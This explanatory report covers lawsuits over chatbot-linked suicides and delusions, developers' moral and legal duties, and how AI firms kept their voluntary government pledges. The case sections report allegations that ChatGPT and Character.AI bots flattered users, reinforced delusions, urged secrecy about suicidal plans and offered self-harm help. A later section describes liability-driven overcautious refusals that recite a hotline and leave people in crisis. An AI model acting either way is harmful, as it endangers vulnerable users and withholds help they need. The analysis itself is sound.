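# Industry responsibility for AI harms: what developers' commitments require and how companies have responded

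## Chatbots, the companies behind them and the harms on record

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. The chatbots now facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next words and can therefore discuss nearly any subject. The best known, OpenAI's ChatGPT, had more than 800 million weekly users in autumn 2025, according to the Australian Psychological Society. Character.AI, which offers conversation with fictional or real-life personalities, is a companion chatbot, a type people use for a continuing personal or emotional relationship. A July 2025 study by the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and more than half used one regularly (cited in Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*).

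Some users of these products have died or become seriously ill, and they or their families blame the chatbot. Whether a company should be held responsible depends largely on what it controlled.

### From developer to user

A developer trains a model and decides how it behaves. A deployer offers a service that runs on a model, whether or not it trained the model. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, while a retailer that uses another company's model in its customer-service chat is only a deployer. An app store distributes the product and shows its age rating. Users talk to the chatbot, and on some services they also help write the character it plays.

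Character.AI shows how complicated the chain of companies behind a chatbot can be. *Order* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out its history as a plaintiff alleged it. Two Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, worked on a conversational model called LaMDA, which Google declined to release in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left and founded Character Technologies, which trained its own model, put it on the web about a year later and launched a mobile app through the Apple and Google stores in May 2023. Until August 2024 the app was rated for ages 12 and up. Users could create a character by entering a name, a description and a definition, though the plaintiff says the characters came mostly from the company's own programming and training data. Google supplied cloud computing, and in August 2024 it struck a $2.7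 billion deal that gave it a licence to the model and brought both founders back. Google argued in court that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

A developer can shape what a chatbot does at five points.

- Training sets general tendencies. One of them is sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with and flattering users even when they are wrong or at risk. Training gives no guarantee about any single reply, which is why the other four points exist.
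- Written instructions tell the model how to handle particular subjects. Lawyers for the family of Adam Raine, a California teenager, allege in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* that ChatGPT's original instructions made it refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, they say, OpenAI told it instead to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to leave the conversation, while also not encouraging self-harm. They allege a second loosening in February 2025, when OpenAI took the subject off its list of disallowed content and asked the model for extra care.
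- Filters are separate software that checks messages and can block or divert them. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it was starting to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower "reasoning" model that, by its account, applies safety guidelines more consistently, as Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported.
- Product design covers everything around the text: whether the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, how human it seems, whether a parent can get an alert. Character.AI's characters stuttered, and an ellipsis appeared while they "typed", as in an ordinary messaging app.
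- Monitoring of accounts lets a company look across a user's history and intervene. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI's systems picked out 377 of Adam's messages as self-harm content and that the company let the conversations run on, according to Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*.

A deployer that rents a model usually plays no part in its original training, but it can write instructions, add filters, design the product and monitor user accounts. This division matters because a plaintiff who says a chatbot was badly made has to identify a decision and who made it.

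### Kinds of harm

Most of what the public knows about these injuries comes from complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit and give one side's account. The examples below are allegations unless otherwise noted.

- Encouragement of self-harm. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His father's suit alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical talk, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he asked whether he should end his life, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).
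- Reinforced delusions. Mariah Hill sued OpenAI in October 2026. Her lawyers at the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) say that ChatGPT exploited her longing to communicate with a dead loved one over several months, and that she developed psychosis, from which she is now recovering.
- Sexual or manipulative exchanges with minors. In September 2025 Megan Garcia gave the US Senate copies of sexually explicit messages that Character.AI's chatbots had sent to her 14-year-old son, as she described in Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*. Another family, among those that agreed to settle with the company in January 2026, alleged that a chatbot had encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and had called killing his parents a reasonable answer to limits on screen time.
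- Dangerous medical advice. The parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy, sued in October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT drew up the schedule by which she came off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. No court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death, as EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) noted.
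- Harm to people who never used the chatbot. Suzanne Adams's son killed her in August 2025 and then himself. That much is fact. The allegation, which The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* summarised, is that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him.

These categories overlap. The Adams killing is also a case of reinforced delusion, and plaintiffs attribute many of these harms to a product that goes along with what the user already thinks. The list is also incomplete. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists poor tax advice, damage to critical thinking, the collection of children's data and misbehaving autonomous agents among the states' complaints.

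### Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. According to his mother's account, as summarised by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, he talked to characters that included a teacher and a "licensed CBT therapist", but mostly to figures from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the exchanges were romantic and sexual. Within a couple of months he was addicted. He withdrew to his bedroom, quit the school basketball team and paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and attributed his troubles to social media. His parents took his phone away on February 23, 2024. Five days later he found it and wrote to his favourite character that he could come home right now. It replied, "please do my sweet king". He died by suicide shortly afterwards.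 His mother, Garcia, who is a lawyer, sued that October. She says hers was the first wrongful-death suit in the United States against an AI company over a suicide.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry and Spanish. His parents say that by late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. They allege that it gave him information about methods from January 2025, urged him to keep his intentions from his family, and offered to draft a farewell note five days before he died on April 11, 2025. By their count, his chats rose from a few dozen a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and over the whole period Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. They sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT had not caused the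 death. In its filing, as Claims Journal (2025) reported, OpenAI cited suicidal thoughts that Adam dated to several years before he used the product, more than 100 occasions on which ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources or trusted people, and his statements that people around him had ignored his cries for help.

The two cases differ in how much of this is agreed. No court ever tried the facts of the Setzer case. In May 2025, the case was at a stage where the judge had to assume that the complaint was true, and the defendants relied mainly on legal arguments that the constitutional protection of free speech barred the claims and that the app was not a "product". Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, and the filings contain no admission of liability. The messages are in the court record, but the claim that the app made Sewell ill or led to his death remains his mother's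 allegation.

Both sides in the Raine case argue from the same chat logs, and they agree that Adam discussed suicide with ChatGPT over months and that it sometimes pointed him to help. They disagree about what the rest of the logs show. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI called the family's quotations selective and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. OpenAI's count of referrals does not answer the family's central charge. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line and, a few messages later, supply what the user asked for, so both the count and the quotations could be accurate. The suit is part of a coordinated group in San Francisco that had grown to 33 suits by December 2026.

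### Why nobody knows how many

The conversations are private, and Sewell's therapist did not know about his. Even after a death, relatives may struggle to learn what was said. Garcia testified that she was not allowed to read her son's final words because Character Technologies claimed them as trade secrets. The Habib family says it went three months without information while the Lebanese authorities examined Mathias's devices. The company usually has the fullest record, and in most places no law requires it to report that a user came to harm.

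That leaves two kinds of figures, and neither is a count of injuries. The first comes from the companies. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. These figures measure distress among users. Some people in any population that large are in crisis, and the percentages do not show whether the chatbot helped them, hurt them or made no difference. OpenAI also chose the categories and did the measuring. It estimated that the model's replies now fall short of the behaviour it wants 65% to 80% less often, but that does not show what happened to the people who read them.

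The other number is the count of lawsuits. The California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, and the total has nearly tripled since. Five of the eight cases in the original request for coordination concerned deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The count can understate harm because it leaves out families who never found the chats or a lawyer, and it can overstate harm because it includes claims that may fail. Its growth also partly reflects publicity and the work of a few specialised law firms.

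Causation is even harder to establish. Suicide seldom has a single cause, and the people who rely most on a chatbot may be those who were already most unwell. Adam Raine's parents attribute the rise in his use to the February 2025 change in ChatGPT's instructions, but a worsening crisis could have led him to use the chatbot more whatever its instructions were, and his crisis and his use could have intensified each other. Researchers would normally compare similar people with and without the exposure, which they cannot do with a single set of transcripts. The transcripts can show what the chatbot wrote and what the company's systems had detected by then, which is why so much of the legal argument is about conduct.

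### Four sources of obligation

If a user tells a chatbot that he wants to die and the chatbot continues the conversation as before, the developer may have failed him in four senses.

A company may have breached a moral duty, which exists whether or not anyone wrote it down and which people enforce by blaming the company, resigning or taking their business elsewhere. Or it may have broken a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law required and that carries no penalty of its own. OpenAI made such a commitment in September 2025, when it previewed 120 days of planned improvements. Missing a date would by itself only have embarrassed the company.

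A duty enforced through lawsuits has more force, but courts usually enforce it only after someone has been injured. Judges have developed most of these duties case by case, and the injured person or their family must sue and prove both the breach and the harm. A law-journal article, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), lists familiar doctrines that plaintiffs are now trying to apply to chatbots. They include negligence (carelessness), wrongful death and strict product liability, which can hold a maker responsible for a defective product without proof of carelessness. The usual remedy is money, though the Raines also want a court to order OpenAI to add safeguards. For a statutory duty, a legislature writes the requirement in advance and says who enforces it, often a regulator or an attorney general. That enforcer may be able to seek a penalty without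 proving that the breach injured anyone.

Four of the early ChatGPT suits rest partly on a California criminal statute against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and cite its alleged breach as evidence of negligence. A company's promises can also acquire legal weight. The eight state suits of October 2026 use OpenAI's own assurances as evidence against it. Their main allegation is that the company told the public its products were safe without good grounds for saying so.

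## What developers are said to owe users and the public

People disagree about what moral duties developers have. *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (2025) compared four developers' promises with their chatbots' answers. It noted that the industry has no common definition of responsible AI, so users have few standards to hold a company to.

The closest thing to an agreed standard is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed that June, eleven years before ChatGPT was released. The principles apply to companies of every size. Under them, a company should avoid harming people's rights, try to prevent or reduce harm linked to its products, and help to repair harm it has caused. These expectations go beyond compliance with national law, but they create no new obligations in international law, so a company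 does not break the law merely by falling short of them.

Together, the principles and later writing on AI yield seven obligations for a chatbot maker: to test before release, design against foreseeable misuse, warn, watch for harm after release, act in the user's interest, disclose, and repair or compensate.

### Why a developer would owe anything

Developers control what a chatbot does and know far more about it than anyone else. A user sees only their own conversations, while the company can compare millions. The law professors Balkin and Zittrain stressed that digital businesses in general can monitor their users much better than users can monitor them. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, applies the point to AI assistants. Users cannot inspect the training data or the tests, and changing the settings or leaving does not protect them from decisions the developer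 makes for its own reasons. Control and knowledge are probably the strongest ground for holding developers responsible, because it makes little sense to ask users to prevent a harm that only the developer can see.

Profit is a weaker reason for holding developers responsible. If a company earns money from a risky product, it seems fair that it should help compensate people the product hurts. But the duty to test a product doesn't depend on profit, since a charity's free chatbot could cause the same injury. Profit matters more as a reason for suspicion, because a company that earns more from longer conversations is badly placed to judge whether they are good for the user.

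A developer can be sure that some of its users are vulnerable because they are ill, lonely or very young, but it can't know in advance which ones. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), a paper on young American adults, draws on the ethics of care, a tradition that starts from people's dependence on one another. On that view, a developer must also consider how its chatbot affects users' friendships and family ties.

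The last ground for developers' obligations is the promises they make. A company that tells parents its product is safe gives them a reason to be less watchful. Lange adds that a promise need not be in words. A chatbot built for companionship or advice expresses constancy and concern, and by building it that way the developer invites people to rely on it, even if the terms of service include a disclaimer.

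### Taking care

A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid causing foreseeable harm. Drivers, for example, owe this duty to pedestrians. As a moral idea, it explains why developers are said to owe users and the public careful testing and design, warnings about risks, and monitoring. Courts have their own tests for carelessness and defective products, which a later section covers.

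The UN asks companies to assess risks to people, as well as to the business, before a launch or a major policy change, and to consult people the product might affect. For a chatbot maker, that would apply to rewritten instructions as well as new models. That standard would have required a separate assessment of each of the two changes that the Raine family says OpenAI made to ChatGPT's self-harm instructions.

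**Design.** A developer should expect any misuse that a sensible person would, including attempts to talk the chatbot out of its rules. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that developers, as experts, owe more than ordinary users do. It also argues that a company with weak safeguards should not escape blame by pointing to the user who got round them, unless the attempt was sophisticated. Telling a chatbot that a question is for a short story would hardly count as sophisticated.

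**Warning users** is the easiest obligation to meet, and it leaves the decision with them. Lange doubts that a notice at sign-up does much to counter sycophancy, because users forget it or assume that their current conversation is an exception. A user who has just been called unusually perceptive by a chatbot is unlikely to attribute the compliment to a known flaw in the software. For a warning to work, the chatbot would have to give it during the conversation and also stop flattering the user.

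**Monitoring.** Some harms build up over months, and the person harmed may be the last to notice. Lange argues that a developer that could detect such a pattern but doesn't look for it is in breach, even if it could not have prevented the injury. Fiduciary law limits the duty to inquire to what is reasonable, but Lange wants outsiders with access to the company's systems and cost figures to review its judgement of what it can afford, and to be free to publish what they find. There are precedents for monitoring a product more closely once it is in use. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* recounts how the US Food and Drug Administration restructured its reporting requirements for radiation equipment after software-related accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine.

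When the developer and the deployer are different companies, Lange assigns each duty to the company that controls the relevant decision, so a deployer would have to watch over its own users.

### Loyalty to the user

The duty of loyalty is meant to stop a company, even a careful one, from putting itself first. It comes from the law on fiduciaries, people such as trustees and lawyers who hold something valuable for another person and must use it in that person's interest. Balkin (2014), in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, proposed treating some online services as "information fiduciaries", which could not use what they learn about their users against them. He wanted the duty to vary with the trust a service invites, so Facebook would owe its users less than a psychotherapist owes patients.

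Lange's version for chatbots is stricter because a company can breach it without harming anyone. A trustee who puts trust money into a venture from which she profits does wrong even if the venture succeeds, because nobody can rely on judgement exercised under such a conflict. A company that tunes its chatbot to keep people talking, at the expense of their interests, does wrong in the same way. It should remove the conflict or, if it can't, insulate decisions about users from the commercial side, for example with separate teams and independent reviews. If that fails, it should stop. Lange suspects that insulation will be difficult because measures of engagement are closely tied to what the training rewards. In its strongest form, the argument would rule out some commercial chatbots.

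Khan and Pozen (2019) made the best-known criticism of the fiduciary idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. Lina Khan later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency. Khan and Pozen's *Symposium* post argues from the example of Facebook. The company's directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users, and its paying customers are advertisers. It supplies a communications network, which is very different from a doctor's individual judgement. Most of its users do not know what data it gathers, so they can hardly have consented to the relationship. Khan and Pozen also feared that a comforting label would distract lawmakers from what they saw as the real problem, the company's business model and market dominance.

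Part of this criticism fits chatbots badly, because they respond to the individual, often on medical or intimate subjects, and some users, including Sewell Setzer, have paid for the service. The conflict with shareholders applies equally to chatbots. Tuch (2021), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replied that corporate law would oblige directors to comply with duties to users, and that fiduciary law has been applied despite strong self-interest before, in asset management. That answers the legal objection but leaves open whether managers would in practice choose a safer and less absorbing product. Tuch also accepted that the scope of the duties needs much more precision.

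### Disclosure and repair

Developers should share the facts they have that users need to protect themselves. Lange would require developers to tell users before an update changes how a chatbot behaves, and to explain why. Such changes can hurt users. When the makers of Replika, a companion chatbot, altered its behaviour without telling users, the share of posts about mental health in a user community rose about fivefold, according to research that Lange cites.

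The public also has a claim to information. The UN expects a company whose operations carry severe risks to report formally on how it handles them, in enough detail for outsiders to judge its response. It allows companies to withhold legitimate commercial secrets, but they can easily interpret this exception too broadly. The trade-secret claim that Megan Garcia described to the Senate may be an example.

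A company that caused or contributed to harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in providing one. Under the UN principles, the remedy can be an apology, money, rehabilitation or a guarantee that the same thing will not happen again. Companies should also run a complaints channel that people can use without first going to court. The duty to repair harm is unusual among the seven obligations because the UN applies it even when the company could not have predicted or prevented the harm.

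Changing the product is part of repair only if the change is made and works. OpenAI described longer-term changes after a 16-year-old's death, but *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, classed them as "announced only". The UN principles also call on companies to track whether their response is effective and to ask the people affected.

### Many hands

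Blaming someone for a breach requires identifying who committed it, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computers make this harder. On the account of blame she used, a person is to blame for a harm if their faulty action caused it. Systems built by many people create the problem of "many hands", in which the person closest to an accident is often not the one whose decision led to it.

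*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) updates Nissenbaum's 1996 argument. One group chooses the data, others train the model and pick the best version, and another company may then adapt the result for a purpose the original team never considered. The paper also revisits three other barriers from 1996, each of which has a counterpart among chatbots. A company can describe a dangerous reply as one of the errors that any statistical system makes. It can blame "the AI", although software has no moral agency (Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting). Or it can disclaim responsibility in its terms of service. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) describes how the burden then falls on individuals who may already be vulnerable and who have to judge for themselves whether the chatbot's advice is any good.

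Cooper and colleagues do not think that any of this excuses anyone. They regard tracing a harm to a component as a technical problem that people can solve. Society can also name in advance who must answer for a system, such as a corporate officer, whether or not that person caused the harm. The UN principles offer a way to divide responsibility among companies:

- A company that causes harm should stop and provide a remedy.
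- A company that contributes to harm should stop contributing, press the others involved to change, and help with the remedy.
- A company linked to the harm only through a business partner should use what influence it has, but it need not pay.

If Google's account of its part in Character.AI is right, it might belong in the last group, as a supplier of cloud computing. This argument is harder for OpenAI to make about ChatGPT, because it is both developer and deployer. Many people may be involved, but they work for one company, so the many-hands problem is a better defence for an individual engineer than for the employer.

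### Choice, unforeseen uses and lost help

Adults read bleak novels and talk to friends about death, and few people think a bookseller should ask customers about their mood. A chatbot that responds to every dark remark by checking on the user's welfare treats its users as patients. Lange argues that developers have a duty not to treat users this way. If a developer makes its assistant resist users more because it believes they would be better off, Lange considers this a breach of good faith, even if the developer announces the change and loses money by it. The developer may be right about what is good for users, but they never gave it authority to decide that. He makes exceptions for meeting legal requirements, preventing abuse, and protecting children and third parties. In other cases, he thinks the developer should justify the change and, where possible, let users choose.

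The usual reply is that a choice deserves respect only if the person making it has the relevant facts and nobody is manipulating them. A severe crisis can also temporarily impair judgement. Respect for autonomy is therefore a reason for warnings, disclosure and loyalty, as well as a reason not to override what a user asks for. It is a much weaker reason when the user is a child, and it doesn't apply to people who never chose to use the product.

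The developer of a general-purpose tool can't list everything people will do with it, and it would be unfair to blame the developer for a use nobody could have imagined. Emotional support, however, is a foreseeable use. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% of whom had used AI assistants for emotional support, companionship or social conversation. A developer can foresee that some users will be in danger, even if it can't tell which ones. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* adds that developers are inconsistent if they confidently predict large benefits from their products and then claim that harm is impossible to predict.

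The most serious objection to strict duties is that they could leave people with less help. In England, fewer than half of 16- to 74-year-olds with symptoms of common mental health conditions reported receiving medication or therapy. In *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report estimates that 13 to 17 million American adults turn to general chatbots for mental health support. They argue that some developers, afraid of liability, have built products that refuse to engage with a person in crisis and recite a hotline number. A teenager confiding in someone for the first time may take that as a rejection and not try again. Several of the authors work or worked for Microsoft, which sells a chatbot and has an interest in lighter liability, though others are academics and clinicians.

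A survey for the charity Mental Health UK in late 2025 found both benefits and harms. Among people who had used chatbots for their mental health, 66% found them beneficial and 20% said the chatbots had helped avoid a possible crisis. But 11% reported receiving harmful information about suicide, and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. These figures reflect users' own impressions, and subtracting one from another would not give a net effect. Under the UN principles, a company's good works elsewhere also do not offset a failure to respect someone's rights.

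Kaveladze and colleagues want chatbots to act like trained "community helpers", such as teachers or religious leaders who learn to spot a crisis, ask about it directly, stay with the person and help find realistic support. This is a better account of reasonable care than a referral alone, and it asks more of the developer. They also suggest protecting companies from liability if they can show that they follow agreed guidelines. Balkin and Zittrain once suggested a similar trade for privacy, in which firms that accepted fiduciary duties would gain relief from many state laws. Pozen, in an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, described this as firms agreeing not to behave like con artists and escaping liability in return. Whether such protection is a good trade depends on how strict the guidelines are and who checks compliance.

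### A user in growing despair

Imagine a man of 35 who lives alone and uses a general-purpose chatbot to write job applications. His messages become bleaker over four weeks.

| Stage | What the obligations require | Where they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Test long conversations in which distress emerges slowly; fix what fails | Realistic tests need real conversations, which are private |
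| Week 1: he mentions sleeping badly | Tell him what the chatbot remembers and who may read his chats; acknowledge the remark | Probing every bad night would be intrusive |
| Weeks 2 and 3: he has stopped seeing friends, barely eats and sees no point in applying | Connect the remarks; ask how he is; encourage contact with other people; do nothing to prolong his use | He asked for help with a letter |
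| Week 4: he writes that he wants to die | Ask about immediate danger; give no harmful information; help him reach a person | Privacy against intervention |
| Afterwards | Keep the record; investigate; correct the fault; compensate if the company contributed to harm | His family's wish to know against his privacy |

Current models do worst in the middle weeks. In June and July 2026, Peart and colleagues gave six models conversations about everyday tasks in which a user let slip five worrying details, either all in one message or spread over 21. Mental health support workers had set the standard for a good reply. Their expectations barely changed when the details were spread out, but the models' replies changed a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 met the standard in 59% of conversations when the details came together and 3% when they were spread out. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the best performer,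 met it in 97% and 87% respectively.

The researchers tested models without a consumer product's instructions, memory and filters, so the man's actual chatbot might do better. Another Claude model graded the replies, though its grades closely matched a researcher's own scores for 80 of them. Even so, the result bears on what counts as adequate testing, because testing only explicit statements of distress does not cover cases like this man's.

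His request for a letter also creates a conflict between caring for him and respecting his autonomy. Peart and colleagues note that OpenAI's published rules prohibit its models from ever overriding what a user has asked for, while Anthropic's ask Claude to protect the user's interests and volunteer information the user would want. They could not show that this difference explains the gap. The conflict seems manageable at this stage, since a chatbot can ask how he is and still finish the letter.

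People who agree that a developer must act when a user is at risk of self-harm disagree about how. The Center for Humane Technology, which advised the Raine family's lawyers, faults ChatGPT in its *Litigation Case Study* for failing to disengage while self-harm flags on Adam Raine's account rose tenfold. Kaveladze and colleagues think that abandoning a person at such a moment is itself a failure. A chatbot could address both concerns by refusing the dangerous request and continuing to talk with the user about the danger.

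Privacy is a harder problem, because the company can notice a decline over four weeks only if it keeps and analyses very personal conversations. Lange concedes that this gives the company more power over the user. He accepts that a developer may choose a system it cannot see into to protect privacy, but not to avoid finding out. Alerting someone outside the company is a larger step. Balkin noted that the government generally needs a very good reason to make a professional disclose a client's secret. A credible and immediate danger to life would seem to be a good enough reason, but poor sleep and a lost appetite would not. The section on harm to others covers whether the company must call the police or warn a possible victim.

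Chatbot companies are certain to underestimate some users' risk of suicide and overestimate others'. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk when they last saw them. A company that waits for certainty before reporting will miss people, and one that reports every sad remark will send strangers to the homes of people who were only having a bad week. Reporting may also discourage users from saying how they feel. In an experiment with a virtual interviewer, people who believed that no human was involved were less afraid to disclose things about themselves. There is therefore a case for talking with the user first, then offering to contact someone they trust, and alerting others without the user's consent only when the user's life is in immediate danger.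 Companies should explain this rule in the first week of use, while conversations are still about everyday matters.

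## Pledges made to governments and how far they have been kept

Between July 2023 and September 2026, leading AI developers made four sets of promises to governments about the safety of their models. All four are voluntary and carry no penalties. Most of the clauses concern dangers on a national or global scale, such as models that help people build weapons. The wording most relevant to a case like Sewell Setzer's is a phrase about protecting children in the 2023 White House pledge. Character Technologies, which ran the chatbot he used, never signed that pledge.

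| Pledge | Who signed | Main promise | Who checks | Nearest clause to an individual user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies by July 2024 | Test, secure and report on new frontier models | Nobody | "Protecting children" |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework that sets limits on severe risks | The companies, which may share details with governments | Assessing risks from foreseeable use |
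| New Delhi commitments, February 2026 | International and Indian developers | Share usage data and test models in more languages | The companies | Testing in the user's own language |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, September 2026 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Set up internal controls and have others check them | An auditor that the company hires | Monitoring a model's "alignment" |

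### The White House commitments of 2023

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In July those four companies, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, made eight promises. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented the pledge as a step toward an executive order and bipartisan legislation.

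The companies promised to do the following:

1. **Red-teaming.** Have people inside and outside the company attack a model to find its flaws. They should look for help with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking ability, control of other systems, and risks to society.
2. **Information sharing.** Tell governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities and about attempts to get round safeguards.
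3. **Security of model weights.** Protect the weights of unreleased models, limit which staff can reach them and watch for insiders who might steal them. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model and try to remove its safeguards.
4. **Outside reports of flaws.** Offer bounties or prizes to people who find vulnerabilities.
5. **Marking AI content.** Develop watermarks or similar tools so that people can recognise AI-generated sound and images.
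6. **Public reporting.** Publish each model's capabilities and limits, the uses it does and doesn't suit, and the results of safety tests.
7. **Research on risks to society.** Study bias and privacy, support the staff who work on safety, and protect children.
8. **Society's greatest challenges.** Build AI for problems such as climate change and cancer detection, and help students, workers and citizens to adapt.

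The companies limited these promises to new, more powerful models. The July version covered models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Read strictly, neither version covers weaker models or new instructions for existing ones. OpenAI was among the first to sign, but both versions would probably exclude the change that the Raine family says it made to ChatGPT's handling of self-harm in February 2025.

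The companies agreed to start immediately and set no end date, saying they would keep the promises until regulation covering the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the pledge. No one was ever assigned to check whether the companies kept it.

Besides the phrase about children, two of the promises have some bearing on chatbot users. In reporting publicly on unsuitable uses, a company could state that a chatbot is no substitute for a therapist, and in red-teaming for risks to society, it could include conversations with people in crisis. A company could do neither and still argue that it had kept its promises.

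### How sixteen companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the first comprehensive check of these pledges in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned excerpts from the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, using what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024.

The indicator on children shows how the scoring worked. The pledge lists "protecting children" in a sentence that begins "Companies commit generally to". The researchers drew four questions from that sentence: does the company support its trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy, and take steps to protect children? For each company, they collected the main public documents, such as blog posts, technical reports and product policies. They then asked Perplexity, an AI search service, what the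 company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit the indicator, and read the pages it linked to. A company scored 1 if its own documents were enough to show steps to protect children, and 0 if they weren't or if the search found nothing.

The pledge does not specify how much protection is enough. The researchers had to write more specific criteria as they went along, and they disagreed about particular scores. The point for protecting children makes up a quarter of a company's mark for research on risks to society and about 3.3 percentage points of its total. It counts for as much as including AI systems in an existing bounty programme for software bugs.

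The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The six highest scorers, all at 60% or above, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher, perhaps because they took the promises more seriously or because they employ more people to write safety documents.

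The companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Scale AI, Salesforce and Stability AI. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, earned roughly eight of the 15 available points. Wang and colleagues point out that the promise is a poor fit for some signatories, because the White House presented the same text to companies that mostly don't develop models.

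### What the scores leave out

A zero means that the researchers found insufficient public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Public reporting was the only one of the eight promises that required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its weights. Some of the 11 companies at zero may have excellent security and others none, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

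Conversely, a high score can overstate how well a company kept its pledges. The researchers used only documents that companies had deliberately released, and left out press reports, leaks and outside analysis. A company that published a good policy and then ignored it would still get the point. OpenAI's score of 83% is therefore consistent with both all the allegations made by the families suing it and the company's denials.

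The yes-or-no marking also gives a thorough programme and a minimal one the same point. A company could earn points for things it would have done anyway, so the study can't show whether signing changed anyone's behaviour. It stops at December 2024, two months after Sewell Setzer's mother sued and eight months before Adam Raine's parents did.

The researchers defend judging companies by what they publish. They argue that the promises were public and that companies control their own scores by deciding what to release. That seems fair if the aim is to find out whether an outsider can hold a company to its word. By that standard, the average company failed to back up nearly half of what it had promised. The score is close to useless as a measure of how safe a product is, and the researchers don't present it as one.

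They made three recommendations for future pledges. Each pledge should state precisely its goal and what would count as proof. Governments should fit pledges to the kind of company making them. The public should be able to verify them, for example through a report each company publishes six months after signing.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

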